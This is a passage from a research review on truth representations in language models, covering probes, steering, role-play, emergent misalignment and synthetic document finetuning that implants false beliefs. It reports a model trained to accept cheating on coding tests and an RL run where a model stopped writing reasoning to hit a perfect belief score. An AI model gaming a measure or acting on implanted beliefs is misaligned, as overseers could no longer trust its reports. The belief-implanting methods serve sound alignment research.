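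The behavioural evidence for this is stronger than the evidence from probes, because the size of the shift depends on which probe is used. Finetuning can rotate a model's truth direction, so Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new probe on each finetuned model, which gave the +0.20 shift on Llama. The shift was only +0.04 with the original model's probe, and +0.39 with the original direction and a new calibration. On Qwen, character training had a larger effect than in-character finetuning with new probes (0.089 and 0.047), but a smaller one with the original probe (0.050 and 0.089).

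The result for emergent misalignment does not depend on the probe in this way. On claims that deny atrocities, the shift on Llama was 0.29 with a new probe and 0.48 with the original. The amount of training does not explain the result either. When Sturgeon and colleagues finetuned Llama on about 7,000 examples of bad medical advice, the shift was 0.44. Finetuning on about the same number of answers in the voice of Ada Lovelace produced a shift of 0.17.

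But the shift is concentrated in a few subjects. On Llama, it averaged only about 0.11 across all 13. The model also misbehaved overtly in only 6% of its answers to open-ended questions.

Defending a claim is an imperfect sign that a model marks it as true. The misaligned models also often defended false claims on the control subjects, such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany", even though the probe scores for these subjects had moved by only 0.01 on Llama. Stubbornness alone does not explain this, because the model defended true statements only 35% of the time.

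Emergent misalignment is more worrying for contained use than role-playing Darwin is. A user who asks for Darwin's opinions has reason to expect Victorian errors. But training on bad medical advice has changed which claims about history the probe classifies as true, and someone who asks a medical chatbot about history hasn't asked it to play a role.

### Why the two studies disagree

Lampinen and colleagues found a reversal in a Qwen3 model given an opposite-day prompt, while Sturgeon and colleagues found only small effects of role-play in a smaller model from the same family. Differences between the models probably do not explain this disagreement, and the methods differ in several other ways.

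Lampinen and colleagues read activations at the word "Yes" or "No", and Sturgeon and colleagues read them at the end of a complete statement. Activations near an answer contain information about what the model is going to say. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last token before Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B answered "True" or "False". The probes could predict the answer whether the prompt asked for honesty or for deception. A probe at the answer itself might likewise respond to whether "Yes" is what the character would say. The opposite-day training data reduce this risk, but a probe can learn to ignore the opposite-day instruction and still respond to a role.

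Sturgeon and colleagues placed their statements in the user's turn, where a model need not agree with them. They report that placing the statements in the assistant's turn did not significantly change the results, but they give no figures. The stories are further evidence that the turn matters little, since they appeared in Gemma's own turn and had little effect. The turn alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

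Truth directions can change between layers. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared the direction from false to true statements when Llama 3.1 8B answered honestly and when a prompt told it to lie. The two directions were roughly parallel in early layers but became nearly opposite in later ones. The same happened when the model agreed with a user's mistake on request, and when it had to say whether an object was on the left or right from another person's viewpoint. The model seems to compute the correct answer and then transform it to suit the task, so lying need not erase its representation of the truth.

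But this does not explain the disagreement well. The reversals in Gemma appeared at the first layer with a readable signal for factuality and remained in later layers. Sturgeon and colleagues took their main readings on Llama from layer 56 of 80, which should be late enough to show a reversal if there was one.

Ying and colleagues tested probes on statements that followed a request to pretend to be a dishonest person. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored around 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together worked well on each of them, including this one. So a single direction did track truth across all the data, but training on ordinary statements alone did not find it.

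Something similar could be true of the chakras conversation. Lampinen and colleagues trained their probe on opposite-day examples but not on role-play. A probe trained on many role-play conversations, labelled by what is actually true, might stay stable where theirs reversed. If it did, the reversal would show that the meaning of their direction changes, not that Gemma has stopped representing the facts about chakras.

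Even a small addition to the prompt can change the truth direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compares the directions found from statements on their own with those found from the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two directions were almost perpendicular in some layers. A control in which both versions ended in a full stop gave results consistent with this, so the difference did not come from the last token.

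Measures of a model's confidence can also shift by different amounts during the same conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) tracked four such measures in Qwen2.5-7B over 200 trivia questions. During attempts to persuade the model to change its answer, the probability it gave to the answer being true fell by 0.26 on average, while a probe's reading fell by only 0.03.

### What the context asserts

The contexts themselves may matter more than any of these differences. A system prompt describes Darwin's life, but it doesn't usually include a claim that the aether exists. In the chakras conversation, by contrast, the model's character has made claims about chakras before the questions are asked, and a truth probe might follow those claims as premises.

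*Truth-value judgment in language models* tests whether probes do this. One example describes a picture of four children playing in water, then states that the children are wet. Other examples use school science, where the model may already have learned the answer. For the science questions, one probe for Llama 2 7B gave answers an average probability of 0.50 on their own, 0.92 after premises that supported them and 0.10 after premises that contradicted them. That probe was trained on examples with premises, but one trained without them still gave 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting ones.

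Much of this sensitivity is unrelated to logic. For probes trained without premises, an unrelated sentence or random characters often moved the score about as much as a relevant premise did. Part of any shift after a long conversation could therefore come simply from having other text in the context. But this cannot fully explain Gemma's shift, because its margin for general science questions stayed fairly stable.

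The same work also moved a premise's activations from "true" towards "false", which lowered the probability of conclusions that followed from it by at most about ten percentage points. So the model seems to use this direction to some extent when it draws inferences, rather than only recording the result there. In a comparison of two versions of OLMo, the one trained to follow instructions was more likely to treat the prompt's assertions as true, even where they conflicted with its own assessment. Both of the role-play studies used models trained to follow instructions.

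However, false text earlier in the context does not always change how probes classify later text. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B five sample questions with answers before the question of interest. Probes classified the final answer with almost the same accuracy whether all five sample answers were correct or three were wrong. In the opposite-day example, two wrong answers were enough to reverse the probe's output, but the user had also asked for wrong answers. The effect may depend on whether the context calls for more wrong answers.

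These results suggest that a probe is most likely to reverse when the model is playing a speaker who has already committed to the relevant claims. This would explain why the chakras conversation had a large effect and the Darwin prompt a small one. It would also explain the results for stories, because a storyteller does not claim that the story is true.

Discussion can also change what models say when they have no obvious role to play. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety, and that Grok 4's stated political beliefs shifted by 27.2% after it read texts from the opposing side. These figures are based on the models' answers, and many of the questions have no agreed answer, so the shifts do not show that the models lost track of any facts.

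A single experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers could have a model play Darwin in a long conversation, repeatedly defending the aether, and then probe it at the end of the statement "The aether transmits light" and at "Yes" and "No" after the question of whether it does. They could repeat both readings with only a system prompt assigning the role, and with the same conversation presented as a scene from a novel. If only the readings at "Yes" and "No" reversed, the probe would probably be responding to what Darwin would say next. If the reading at the end of the statement also reversed, but not when the conversation was presented as a scene from a novel, the role would have changed how the model processes the claim itself.

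## Steering a model's representation of truth

A probe can detect a signal that a model never uses, so researchers also use steering. Similarly, an oven may have two sensors that track its temperature equally well, one for the display and one for the thermostat. You couldn't tell them apart from their readings, but you could by warming each one with a match. Warming the display's sensor changes only the display, while warming the thermostat's sensor makes the oven switch off.

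Some directions are easy to read but poor for steering. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with a general truth direction and with specialised ones that work for only one kind of statement. On 1,024 factual questions, the specialised directions improved the ratio of the correct answer's probability to a wrong answer's by about 5% on average, but the general direction made it about 7% worse. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with whether the model is changing its answer to please a user.

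Successful steering shows that a direction can influence the output, but not that it normally does, because a large added vector can push activations to values they never reach in ordinary use. The effect may also depend on the setting. Lampinen and colleagues found an effect that reversed after a long conversation, and the vector for impossible events sometimes made a small model produce only broken sentences.

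### Why predicting text rewards tracking truth

Ravfogel and colleagues suggest why a model that only learns to predict text would track truth. Their *truth co-occurrence hypothesis* is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the Earth is flat. A model that registers that the first claim is false can therefore better predict the second.

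They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each event. About 2.1% of the labels were "certain-false", and two events from the same article both had this label about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not happen would count as "false".

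The hypothesis is easier to study in artificial data, where each training example is a pair of statements:

*The capital of France is Paris. Churchill's nationality was British.*

Suppose that in 80% of the pairs both answers are correct, and that in the other 20% both are picked at random from a list of 100 answers. A model that has memorised the facts but ignores the first statement should always give "British" a probability of 0.8 + 0.2/100 = 0.802. A model that also checks the first statement can predict more accurately. If that statement gives France's capital as "Rome", the pair must be random, and the model should give "British" a probability of only 0.01. If it gives "Paris", the pair is almost certainly correct, and the probability should be about 0.998.

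With a long list of possible answers, the average saving from checking approaches

*−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)* bits per prediction,

where *ρ* is the share of correct pairs. The saving is 0.72 bits when *ρ* is 0.8, and it peaks at 1 bit when half the pairs are correct.

### How a one-layer model does it

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a model with a single layer on such pairs and worked out how it checks the first statement. In the simplest version, each subject and each answer has its own entry in the activations. When the model reaches "Churchill's nationality", it averages information from everything it has read and then goes through three steps:

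1. *Recall.* "The capital of France" adds "Paris" to the predicted answers and subtracts "the capital of France" from the subjects.
2. *Comparison.* The stated answer has the opposite effect. "Paris" adds "the capital of France" to the subjects and subtracts "Paris" from the predicted answers, so the two sets of changes cancel. "Rome" instead adds "the capital of Italy" and subtracts "Rome", so nothing cancels and four entries are left over.
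3. *Rescaling.* The model rescales the whole list of activations to a fixed length. Leftover entries take up part of that length, which leaves less for "British".

If every addition and subtraction has the same strength and we ignore the entries for word position, "British" ends up with a value of 0.45 after the true statement, and no other answer is above zero. After the false statement, "British" and "Paris" tie at 0.33. The output stage magnifies differences between values, so the model gives "British" a high probability in the first case but gives "British" and "Paris" equal probability in the second.

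Rescaling also lets a linear probe separate true statements from false ones. An entry that starts out the same for both, such as one for word position, comes out larger when there are no leftovers, and the probe can use that difference. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe could do this at the first answer without rescaling.

They then trained a fuller version on data in which 99% of the pairs were correct. This model memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but it remained confident of the correct second answer even after a false first statement. A truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, around the time the model learned to be less confident in such cases. When every training pair was correct, no truth direction appeared, because it would not have improved the model's predictions.

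Small models trained on pairs of ordinary English sentences went through similar phases. In Pythia-6.9B, a larger model trained on ordinary text, the truth signal developed more gradually, and the researchers found no evidence that rescaling produced it. They present their one-layer model as one way a truth direction can arise, probably not the only one.

### Steering Llama after false statements

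The hypothesis predicts that false statements should make a model less confident of facts it has learned. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in Llama 3 8B with statements about which languages people speak. The correct completion of a statement was about 4.5 times less likely after two false statements than after true ones.

They then steered the model at layer 11. Following Marks and Tegmark, they took the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, and added three times this difference while the model read the prompt. The correct answer tended to become more likely, even after false statements. This fits the idea that misleading text moves activations towards "false", which makes the model rely less on what it has learned, and that steering can undo some of this. But three times the difference is a large push, so the result does not show how much of the original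 drop in confidence depends on this direction. A better test would copy the value along this direction from a run with true statements into a run with false ones.

### A marker for the world or for the document

In the artificial pairs, whenever the first statement is false, the second answer is random too. A signal for "this statement is true" would therefore be almost the same as a signal for "this document is reliable". The two signals would differ in fiction such as *War and Peace*, where a truth direction that only marked the kind of document would treat Napoleon's invasion of Russia the same as the invented love affairs.

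Well-known fiction is also a problem, because in the one-layer model a statement counts as true if it gives the answer that the training data most often give for that subject. "Harry Potter's owl is called Hedwig" therefore counts as true, since text about Harry Potter nearly always agrees on the name, and "Hedwig" would cancel just as "Paris" does. A truth direction that arose only in this way would not distinguish a fictional school like Hogwarts from a real one like Eton, so the model would need a further signal to do so.

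Other explanations of why models favour the truth have similar consequences. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) proposes that random errors are hard to learn because a model has to memorise each one separately, whereas errors that follow a consistent rule can be as easy to learn as the truth. This idea predicted that models would reject wrong rules more easily when the rules took more information to store, but they did not. If the basic idea is still right, little would lead a model to favour the real world over a consistent fictional one such as Middle-earth.

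There is evidence that a model's activations carry information about both the truth of a statement and the truth of the text around it. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a probe on Pythia-6.9B to tell whether the text around a statement was true, and by the end of the model's training the probe scored 0.83, where guessing would score 0.5. The probes that Marks and Tegmark trained work on single sentences with no surrounding text, so activations also carry information about the statement itself. It remains unclear whether one direction represents both.

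Researchers could test what the direction represents by inserting true and false statements into both reliable and unreliable documents, then probing at the end of each inserted statement. They should also put accurate statements about Moscow into a novel and false ones into an encyclopedia. The readings should depend on whether the inserted statement is true if the direction represents what the world is like, and on the surrounding text if it represents the kind of document.

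As a second test, the researchers could steer the model by adding the direction at the inserted statement, then ask it whether the statement is true and measure its predictions of how the document continues. If only the predicted continuation changed, the direction would be a marker for the document.

### The prompt against learned knowledge

When a model answers a question about a story, it has to use the details in the story, even when they contradict what it learned in training. Researchers study whether models rely on the prompt or on their training by using prompts that contradict well-known facts.

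In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) described a competition between recalling a fact and copying from a prompt that contradicts it. They used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", which a model can complete with "Apple" by recalling the fact or "Google" by copying. They traced the outcome to a few *attention heads*, components that carry information forward from earlier tokens.

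Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. Strengthening two heads in GPT-2 small raised the share of factual answers from 5% to 46%. Similar interventions in Llama 3.1 8B, a much newer and larger model, raised it only from 15% to 22%. The prompt's wording also had a large effect. When the prompt ended with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2 gave the factual answer half the time without any intervention. Much of the original competition was therefore between recalling a fact and finishing a repeated sentence, which has little to do with supposing that a statement is true.

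Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for a more general control. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a false context ("The capital of France is London"), a question about it, and an instruction either to ignore the context or to rely only on it. After finetuning the model on this task, they searched layer 16 for a unit vector *u* that encoded which instruction the model had been given. They intended to switch the answer between "Paris" and "London" by copying the component along *u* from a run with one instruction into a run with the other.

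They then removed the instruction and set the component by hand:

*h′ = h − (u·h)u + cu*,

with *c* = 6 for the context and *c* = −6 for learned knowledge. The model gave both answers correctly for 83% of the questions, compared with 95% when it had written instructions. The same direction achieved 73% in the version of the model without this finetuning, which suggests that the control already existed.

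*That's Deprecated!* (2025) applied steering to conflicts in computer programming, with success that varied by task and by which source the researchers wanted the model to follow. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method to find a direction. They took the average activations for questions alone and subtracted the average for the same questions with a contradicting passage. Adding this direction raised the share of learned answers from 33% to 81% in Gemma 2 9B, but only from 47% to 55% in Qwen3-8B. Steering Llama 3.1 8B the other way raised its score on one benchmark for using retrieved documents from 62% to 82%, but had little effect on how well it followed explicit rules.

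This direction may partly represent just the presence of text before the question. Lou and colleagues also derived directions from passages that were irrelevant to the question. On one dataset, these raised the share of learned answers from 16% to 74%. The direction from contradicting passages raised it to 87%, so most of the effect does not require a contradiction.

### Swapping values that occur naturally

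*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) uses the stricter kind of test, which copies values between ordinary runs. Its prompts present the same false claim with different degrees of authority, as in "The grass is definitely purple" and "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple". Qwen2.5-7B followed the claim about 90% of the time with the first wording and 14% with the second.

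To find a direction for authority, they used prompts in which the claim was true, so that the direction could not simply represent a conflict. At eight layers, they then swapped the components along this direction between matching high- and low-authority prompts. They report a score of 68% for Qwen. The score adds the effects of swapping in each direction, so complete success would be 200%, and the average swap closed about a third of the gap in behaviour between the two wordings. A Llama model scored 56% and an OLMo model 30%, and swaps along random directions had almost no effect.

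These directions did not transfer well to other subjects. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from colours closed only 9% of the gap, compared with 57% for one learned from materials. For facts about countries and US states, a direction learned from one subject separated high from low authority almost perfectly in the other, but swapping along it at any single layer hardly changed the answers. The model may therefore carry this signal without using it. However, the successful swaps on colours and materials covered eight layers, so a swap across several layers might have changed the answers here too.

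### Supposing or believing

These controls might seem to switch the model between supposing and believing. At one setting, it would suppose that London is the capital of France, and at the other it would return to what it believes.

But a model that answers "London" might have accepted the passage as true, might be supposing the claim for the sake of the question, or might only be reporting what the passage says. The authority prompts seem closest to testing acceptance, since "definitely" and "unverified rumor" bear on whether to believe a claim. An instruction to rely only on the context is closer to asking the model to suppose the claim.

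Supposing also requires a model to combine the two sources rather than choose one, as the chemistry teacher does when she reasons about phlogiston. In one of Minder and colleagues' tests, the context says that 5 = 9 and the question asks for (5 + 1)/2. The model can reach the answer under that supposition, 5, only by applying ordinary arithmetic to the false premise. Steering was at least competitive with written instructions on such problems, so it does more than make the model copy from the context. Still, the models generally did better when the context stated the answer outright.

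Supposing and believing differ most clearly in what someone goes on to say about the real world. Researchers could present "The grass is purple" to a model as a supposition, as a botanist's finding and as a line from a novel. Each time, they could ask what colour the grass is in the passage and which paint would match a real lawn. Then they could steer the model towards the context and ask both questions again.

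If steering made only the first answer purple, the model could still be only supposing what the novel says. If the model also recommended purple paint, steering would be changing what it asserts about the real world. Steering a model to follow a novel more closely could therefore make the novel affect its answers outside the story more. The experiments on false contexts and authority measured only which of two competing answers the model gave, so they cannot distinguish these outcomes.

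## Training models on false and fictional documents

A historian can read treatises on phlogiston and learn a lot about the theory without coming to believe it. A language model may not be able to do the same in training. When a false passage is in the prompt, any sign that it is false is still there when the model answers a question. After training, only the changed weights remain, and they might encode that certain documents recommend baking cakes at 450°F, or simply that cakes bake at 450°F.

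Researchers mostly study this with synthetic document finetuning (SDF). In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used SDF to implant 24 false claims, including the one about the baking temperature for cakes, which is usually 350°F. They then tested how far the models believed these claims.

### How synthetic document finetuning works

The process starts from a *universe context*, several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true. These include evidence and consequences, because a false claim on its own leaves gaps. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, for example, a reader would want to know whether the year would still be the same length. Four steps follow:

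1. *Planning.* A language model lists kinds of document that could mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, and proposes specific documents of each kind.
2. *Writing.* The model writes the documents, then criticises and revises them.
3. *Mixing.* The researchers put the same short marker at the start of every document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
4. *Training.* They finetune a chat model to predict this text token by token, as in pretraining, but do not train it to produce the marker.

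Slocum and colleagues normally used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. Models trained only on paraphrases of the universe context did about as well on direct questions as models trained on more varied documents, but they applied the claim less often in other tasks.

The marker and the web pages make the model less likely to bring up the claim where it isn't relevant, but the model believes the claim about as strongly as it would without them. For example, a model trained without them on a false story about a drug might mention the drug when someone asks about careers in healthcare policy.

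### How deeply models believe implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues measure *belief depth* by three properties. *Generality* means that the model uses the claim in relevant tasks that don't mention it. They tested this by asking the model for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. *Robustness* means that the belief survives scrutiny and argument. *Internal representation* means that the model's activations for the claim resemble those for true statements.

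The claims ranged from egregious falsehoods, such as the cube law of gravity, to subtle ones, such as that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane. Others concerned recent events, some too recent to appear in the model's training data. Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with two other ways of changing what Llama 3.3 70B says: the most persuasive of 20 system prompts, and *model editing*, which directly alters selected weights to replace one association (such as between cakes and 350°F) with another.

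Model editing did poorly throughout, often changing one aspect of a claim without producing a coherent belief. Prompting and SDF both did well on generality, and the models used most of the claims in practical tasks and in reasoning several steps removed from them.

The researchers tested whether models given a claim through a prompt or through SDF would keep it when challenged. They told each model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that asserted the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted models often gave the claim up, while the models trained with SDF mostly kept it, and some defended it by citing details from the universe context.

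SDF implanted the egregious claims less firmly. A model trained on the cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In general, SDF worked better for claims that the original model had rated as more probable. This initial probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most measures.

Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues instructed Qwen3-32B to reason about six implanted claims for up to 1,200 tokens and look for contradictions. The model reversed its initial position in at most 10% of cases. In one answer about cakes, it described 350°F as common advice but still gave 450°F as its conclusion.

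These tests cannot settle every doubt about whether a model believes a claim. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers check whether SDF has worked in essentially the same way as they would check whether an unmodified model believes something, so both checks share any weakness in those methods. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used SDF to teach a model that cheating on coding tests is acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model defended this view when challenged, but later training it to cheat in this way still made it misbehave more widely. An implanted claim can therefore pass tests of belief without overriding the associations that shape what a model learns from later training.

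### Standard and adversarial probes

Slocum and colleagues trained standard truth probes on general knowledge, then applied them to false claims implanted by either prompting or synthetic document finetuning (SDF). With both methods, the probes classified most of the false claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. The exceptions were mainly egregious claims.

The prompted models often abandoned the same claims when challenged, so a standard probe does not distinguish a claim a model believes from one it is going along with. This is consistent with Lampinen and colleagues' finding that a conversation can reverse a truth probe's output. The probe results for SDF therefore add little to the behavioural results.

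In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 claims they had not trained it on. They trained a probe to tell true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each subject. Because some of the implanted claims were true, the probe could not succeed just by recognising material from synthetic documents.

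These *adversarial probes* identified most of the claims implanted by SDF as false. They missed all the claims about events after the training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. So the probes could not distinguish the most plausible falsehoods from knowledge, but they still found some internal difference for the egregious and subtle ones.

It is unclear what that difference means. When the researchers broke down one adversarial probe into simpler features, some of the features that counted against truth were active on hypothetical scenarios. The model might therefore represent an implanted claim partly as a supposition. But other features responded to how ordinary a text seemed, and the synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than web pages do. As Slocum and colleagues acknowledge, the probe may have responded to this unusual wording, which would not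 imply that the model disbelieved the claims.

### Documents marked as false

The most direct way to test whether a model can learn about a claim without believing it is to train it on documents that label the claim as false. Slocum and colleagues put a warning at the top of every document that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also summarized the false story and pointed out which parts were untrue.

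Both warnings weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. A more conspicuous warning, which called each text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", did no better. Putting warnings in training conversations instead of documents did not help either.

The models could understand the warnings. When shown a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, they easily recognised that it was false. Either they did not apply this ability during training, or they applied it and absorbed the claim anyway. Other signs of reliability also had little effect. It made no clear difference whether the people and institutions in the documents were famous, invented or absent.

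Slocum and colleagues found one change that did work, which was to train a model on conversations whose system prompt gave the false story, said it was false, and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed this prompt and asked ordinary questions, the model did not believe even the plausible claims. The same instruction was less effective at the top of documents, where it stopped models from believing egregious claims but did not fully prevent belief in the rest.

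Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction to pretend causes training to change a part of the model that handles role-play, rather than its usual truthful character. They did not examine the model's internals for such a part. A simpler possibility is that a chat model has already learned to base its replies on the system prompt, so it could fit the training conversations by following that prompt more closely, with little change to what it says when the prompt is absent. This would explain why the conversations worked better than the documents, and why a warning alone failed, since a warning does not specify how the model should answer.

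### A model trained to believe its prompt

Ordinary SDF needs a new round of training for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model to believe any claim placed in a special tag in its system prompt. They generated documents for thousands of false claims and trained Qwen3-8B on them, with each document preceded by its claim in the tag. They included some true claims so that the tag would not simply indicate a falsehood. They also included ordinary questions with no claim or an irrelevant one.

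They tested the model on claims it had not seen in training. Their main measure is the *belief rate*:

*belief rate = responses that act on the claim without citing the prompt / all responses*

If the tag contains the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995 and someone asks how old the company is, the model should calculate the age from 1995 and treat the date as its own knowledge. The model fails if it begins its answer with "According to the provided facts" or mentions the prompt, even if only in its written reasoning.

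On simple questions, the original model's belief rate was 0.09. It rose to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The rise was roughly log-linear, with each tenfold increase in the number of claims adding about 0.1. On claims from two public datasets, the rate was lower but also rose, from about 0.16 after 100 claims to about 0.6 after 4,000.

The trained model was less robust than models that had learned a single claim through SDF. But it still maintained 47% of the false claims after a user challenged it twice, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

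To look for hidden disbelief, Sutradhar and Roger used a *Jacobian lens*, which estimates the words that activations in a middle layer are pushing the model towards. They counted how many of the ten highest-ranked words at each layer meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. At the end of the tag, the averages were as follows:

| Model | False claim in the tag | True claim in the tag |
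|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| Trained on tagged claims | 0.013 | 0.010 |

The original model seems to represent the claim as false, while the trained model barely does. A model that had learned one claim through SDF also scored only 0.006 on that claim but 0.324 on claims implanted in other models, so it could evidently still recognise falsehoods it had not learned.

However, the absence of words like "wrong" does not prove belief. When Nichols and Stich had students pretend to be in a restaurant, the students did not have to keep thinking "this is false". Training on tagged claims also made these words rarer for false statements outside the tag, where the average fell from 1.74 to about 0.3. Part of the change may therefore be that the model became less likely to flag falsehoods in the system prompt, whether tagged or not.

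Sutradhar and Roger then added a stage of *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for chosen behaviour, in this case acting on the claim without ever naming the prompt as its source. This raised the belief rate further, to about the level of ordinary SDF on some tests. But the reward is almost the same as the belief rate, and they warn that training against a measure makes it harder to trust. The model could learn to stop mentioning the tag without believing the claim more strongly. In one early run, the belief rate reached a perfect 1.0 because the model had almost stopped writing out its reasoning, so it had little opportunity to mention the prompt.

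The lens was not part of the reward, so it provides a more independent check. After reinforcement learning, the more words for falsity a claim brought up in the lens, the less often the model stood by it under challenge (correlation −0.37). This relationship was absent before reinforcement learning.

The results were weaker for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. It acted on about 90% of the claims after training on at least 1,000, but it usually cited the prompt when it did so, and acted without citing it at most 20% of the time. It mostly seems to have learned to follow the tag, which is closer to supposing the claims are true than to believing them.

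### Damage to the distinction between real and fictional

A false belief about baking could stay confined to baking. But SDF on unrelated documents made Qwen3-14B much more willing to call Harry Potter real, as Nutter and colleagues found. To measure such damage, they turn the answers to their "real or fictional?" question into a single number:

*p = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))*

If "real" gets a probability of 0.45 and "fictional" gets 0.05, then *p* is 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. The *separation score* is the average *p* for real things minus the average *p* for fictional ones. A score of 1 is perfect, and a model that does not distinguish them scores 0.

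Suppose a model gives 0.98 to the mineral olivine and 0.90 to the village of Ravenglass, an average of 0.94. It gives 0.02 to the invented mineral orrenite and 0.10 to the invented town of Harrowdeen, an average of 0.06. The separation score is the difference between the averages, 0.94 − 0.06 = 0.88. If training raises the values for orrenite to 0.30 and Harrowdeen to 0.50 but leaves the other two unchanged, the invented pair's average rises to 0.40 and the score falls to 0.54.

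The table compares three kinds of training. Nutter and colleagues propose *grafting* as a remedy. They take the model as it was after pretraining, before it became a chatbot, and train it on the documents. They then add the resulting weight changes to the finished chatbot.

| Model and training | Real against famous fiction | Real against invented |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B (Sutradhar and Roger)** | | |
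| No extra training | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| SDF on one false claim | 0.925 | 0.620 |
| Training on tagged claims | 0.985 | 0.842 |
| **Qwen3-14B (Nutter and colleagues)** | | |
| No extra training | 0.848 | 0.874 |
| SDF on the chatbot | 0.386 | 0.314 |
| Grafting | 0.630 | 0.697 |

Ordinary SDF did the most damage in both sets of results. In Qwen3-8B, the damage was almost entirely that the model came to believe in invented things. The average probability it assigned to their being real rose from 0.008 to 0.343, while it remained about 95% confident that real things were real. Its beliefs about famous fiction changed much less, perhaps because it had already learned so much about it.

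The model handled famous fiction far worse in the experiments by Nutter and colleagues. Their documents described invented companies and AI systems as real, which may have taught the model to treat fictional names in general as real. The two studies also used different models and amounts of training, so this explanation is a guess. But false claims do cause some of the same damage. When Nutter and colleagues implanted five false claims, grafting prevented 73% of the loss in separation between real and made-up things.

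The short marker at the start of each document also helped. On Qwen3-14B, it roughly halved the average probability that famous fiction was real (from 51.7% to 25.7%) and that made-up things were real (from 58.8% to 27.7%). But the models showed less of the behaviour the documents were meant to teach.

After SDF, a probe's average score fell from 76% to 60% for real entities and rose from 45% to 50% for made-up ones. By this measure, the model mainly lost confidence in real entities, whereas its answers suggest that it came to accept made-up ones. Nutter and colleagues found damage in both the probe scores and the answers, but it is unclear whether these reflect the same change.

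Training on false claims may also blur a model's distinction between truth and falsehood. A small experiment posted on an online forum used a probe to estimate the probability that simple statements were true. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the average estimate was 0.88 higher for true statements than for false ones. After SDF on one of three egregious claims, this gap narrowed to between 0.67 and 0.78, even with a newly fitted probe. Training on neutral or truthful conversations left the gap almost unchanged, but training on mathematics narrowed it to 0.75, so falsehood may not be the only cause. The test used only 40 statements, and the average gap does not show how many the probe would misclassify.

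### What a label achieves in a prompt and in training

When a false claim is only in the prompt, labelling it as doubtful can limit its influence on a model fairly well. In experiments by Shih and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B was much less likely to follow a claim when the prompt labelled it an unverified rumour. Slocum and colleagues told a model in its prompt to pretend that a false story was true. The model answered as if the story were true, but often dropped the pretence when told to scrutinise its reasoning. This resembles the way a chemistry teacher can reason with phlogiston theory without believing it.

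In training, the same kind of warning label often fails to stop the model from using the claim. A likely reason is that the model learns to predict the documents, which present the claim as true despite the warning. Making "450°F" more probable in text about baking improves this prediction, whether the model does so only when the warning is present or in all such text. If no other training text shows the model how to answer without the warning, training does not discourage it from using the claim everywhere.

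Sutradhar and Roger's results support this explanation. When they trained only on documents with tagged claims, the model often believed the claims even without the tag. When they added ordinary questions with the original model's answers, and kept the changes to the weights small enough, the model's belief in the claims without the tag stayed at its original level. So a model can learn to confine a claim to one context, but it may need examples of what to say outside it.

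Pretraining data contains many such examples for famous fiction, including guides to real schools that leave out Hogwarts. Slocum and colleagues' documents imitated news articles and textbooks, and only the warning clearly marked them as false. Their results therefore do not show that training on novels makes models believe in the characters. A closer test would be to train one model on a new novel about an invented town and another on the same novel plus reviews that discuss the town as fiction, then ask both for hotels in the area.

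The failure of warnings is a serious problem for contained use when the false claim is plausible. The cube law of gravity conflicts with much of what a model has learned, so the model has grounds to reject it even without a warning. A false report of a recent vote conflicts with much less, so the model depends more on the warning, yet warnings made almost no difference for claims of this kind.

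## Attributing a belief to someone without sharing it

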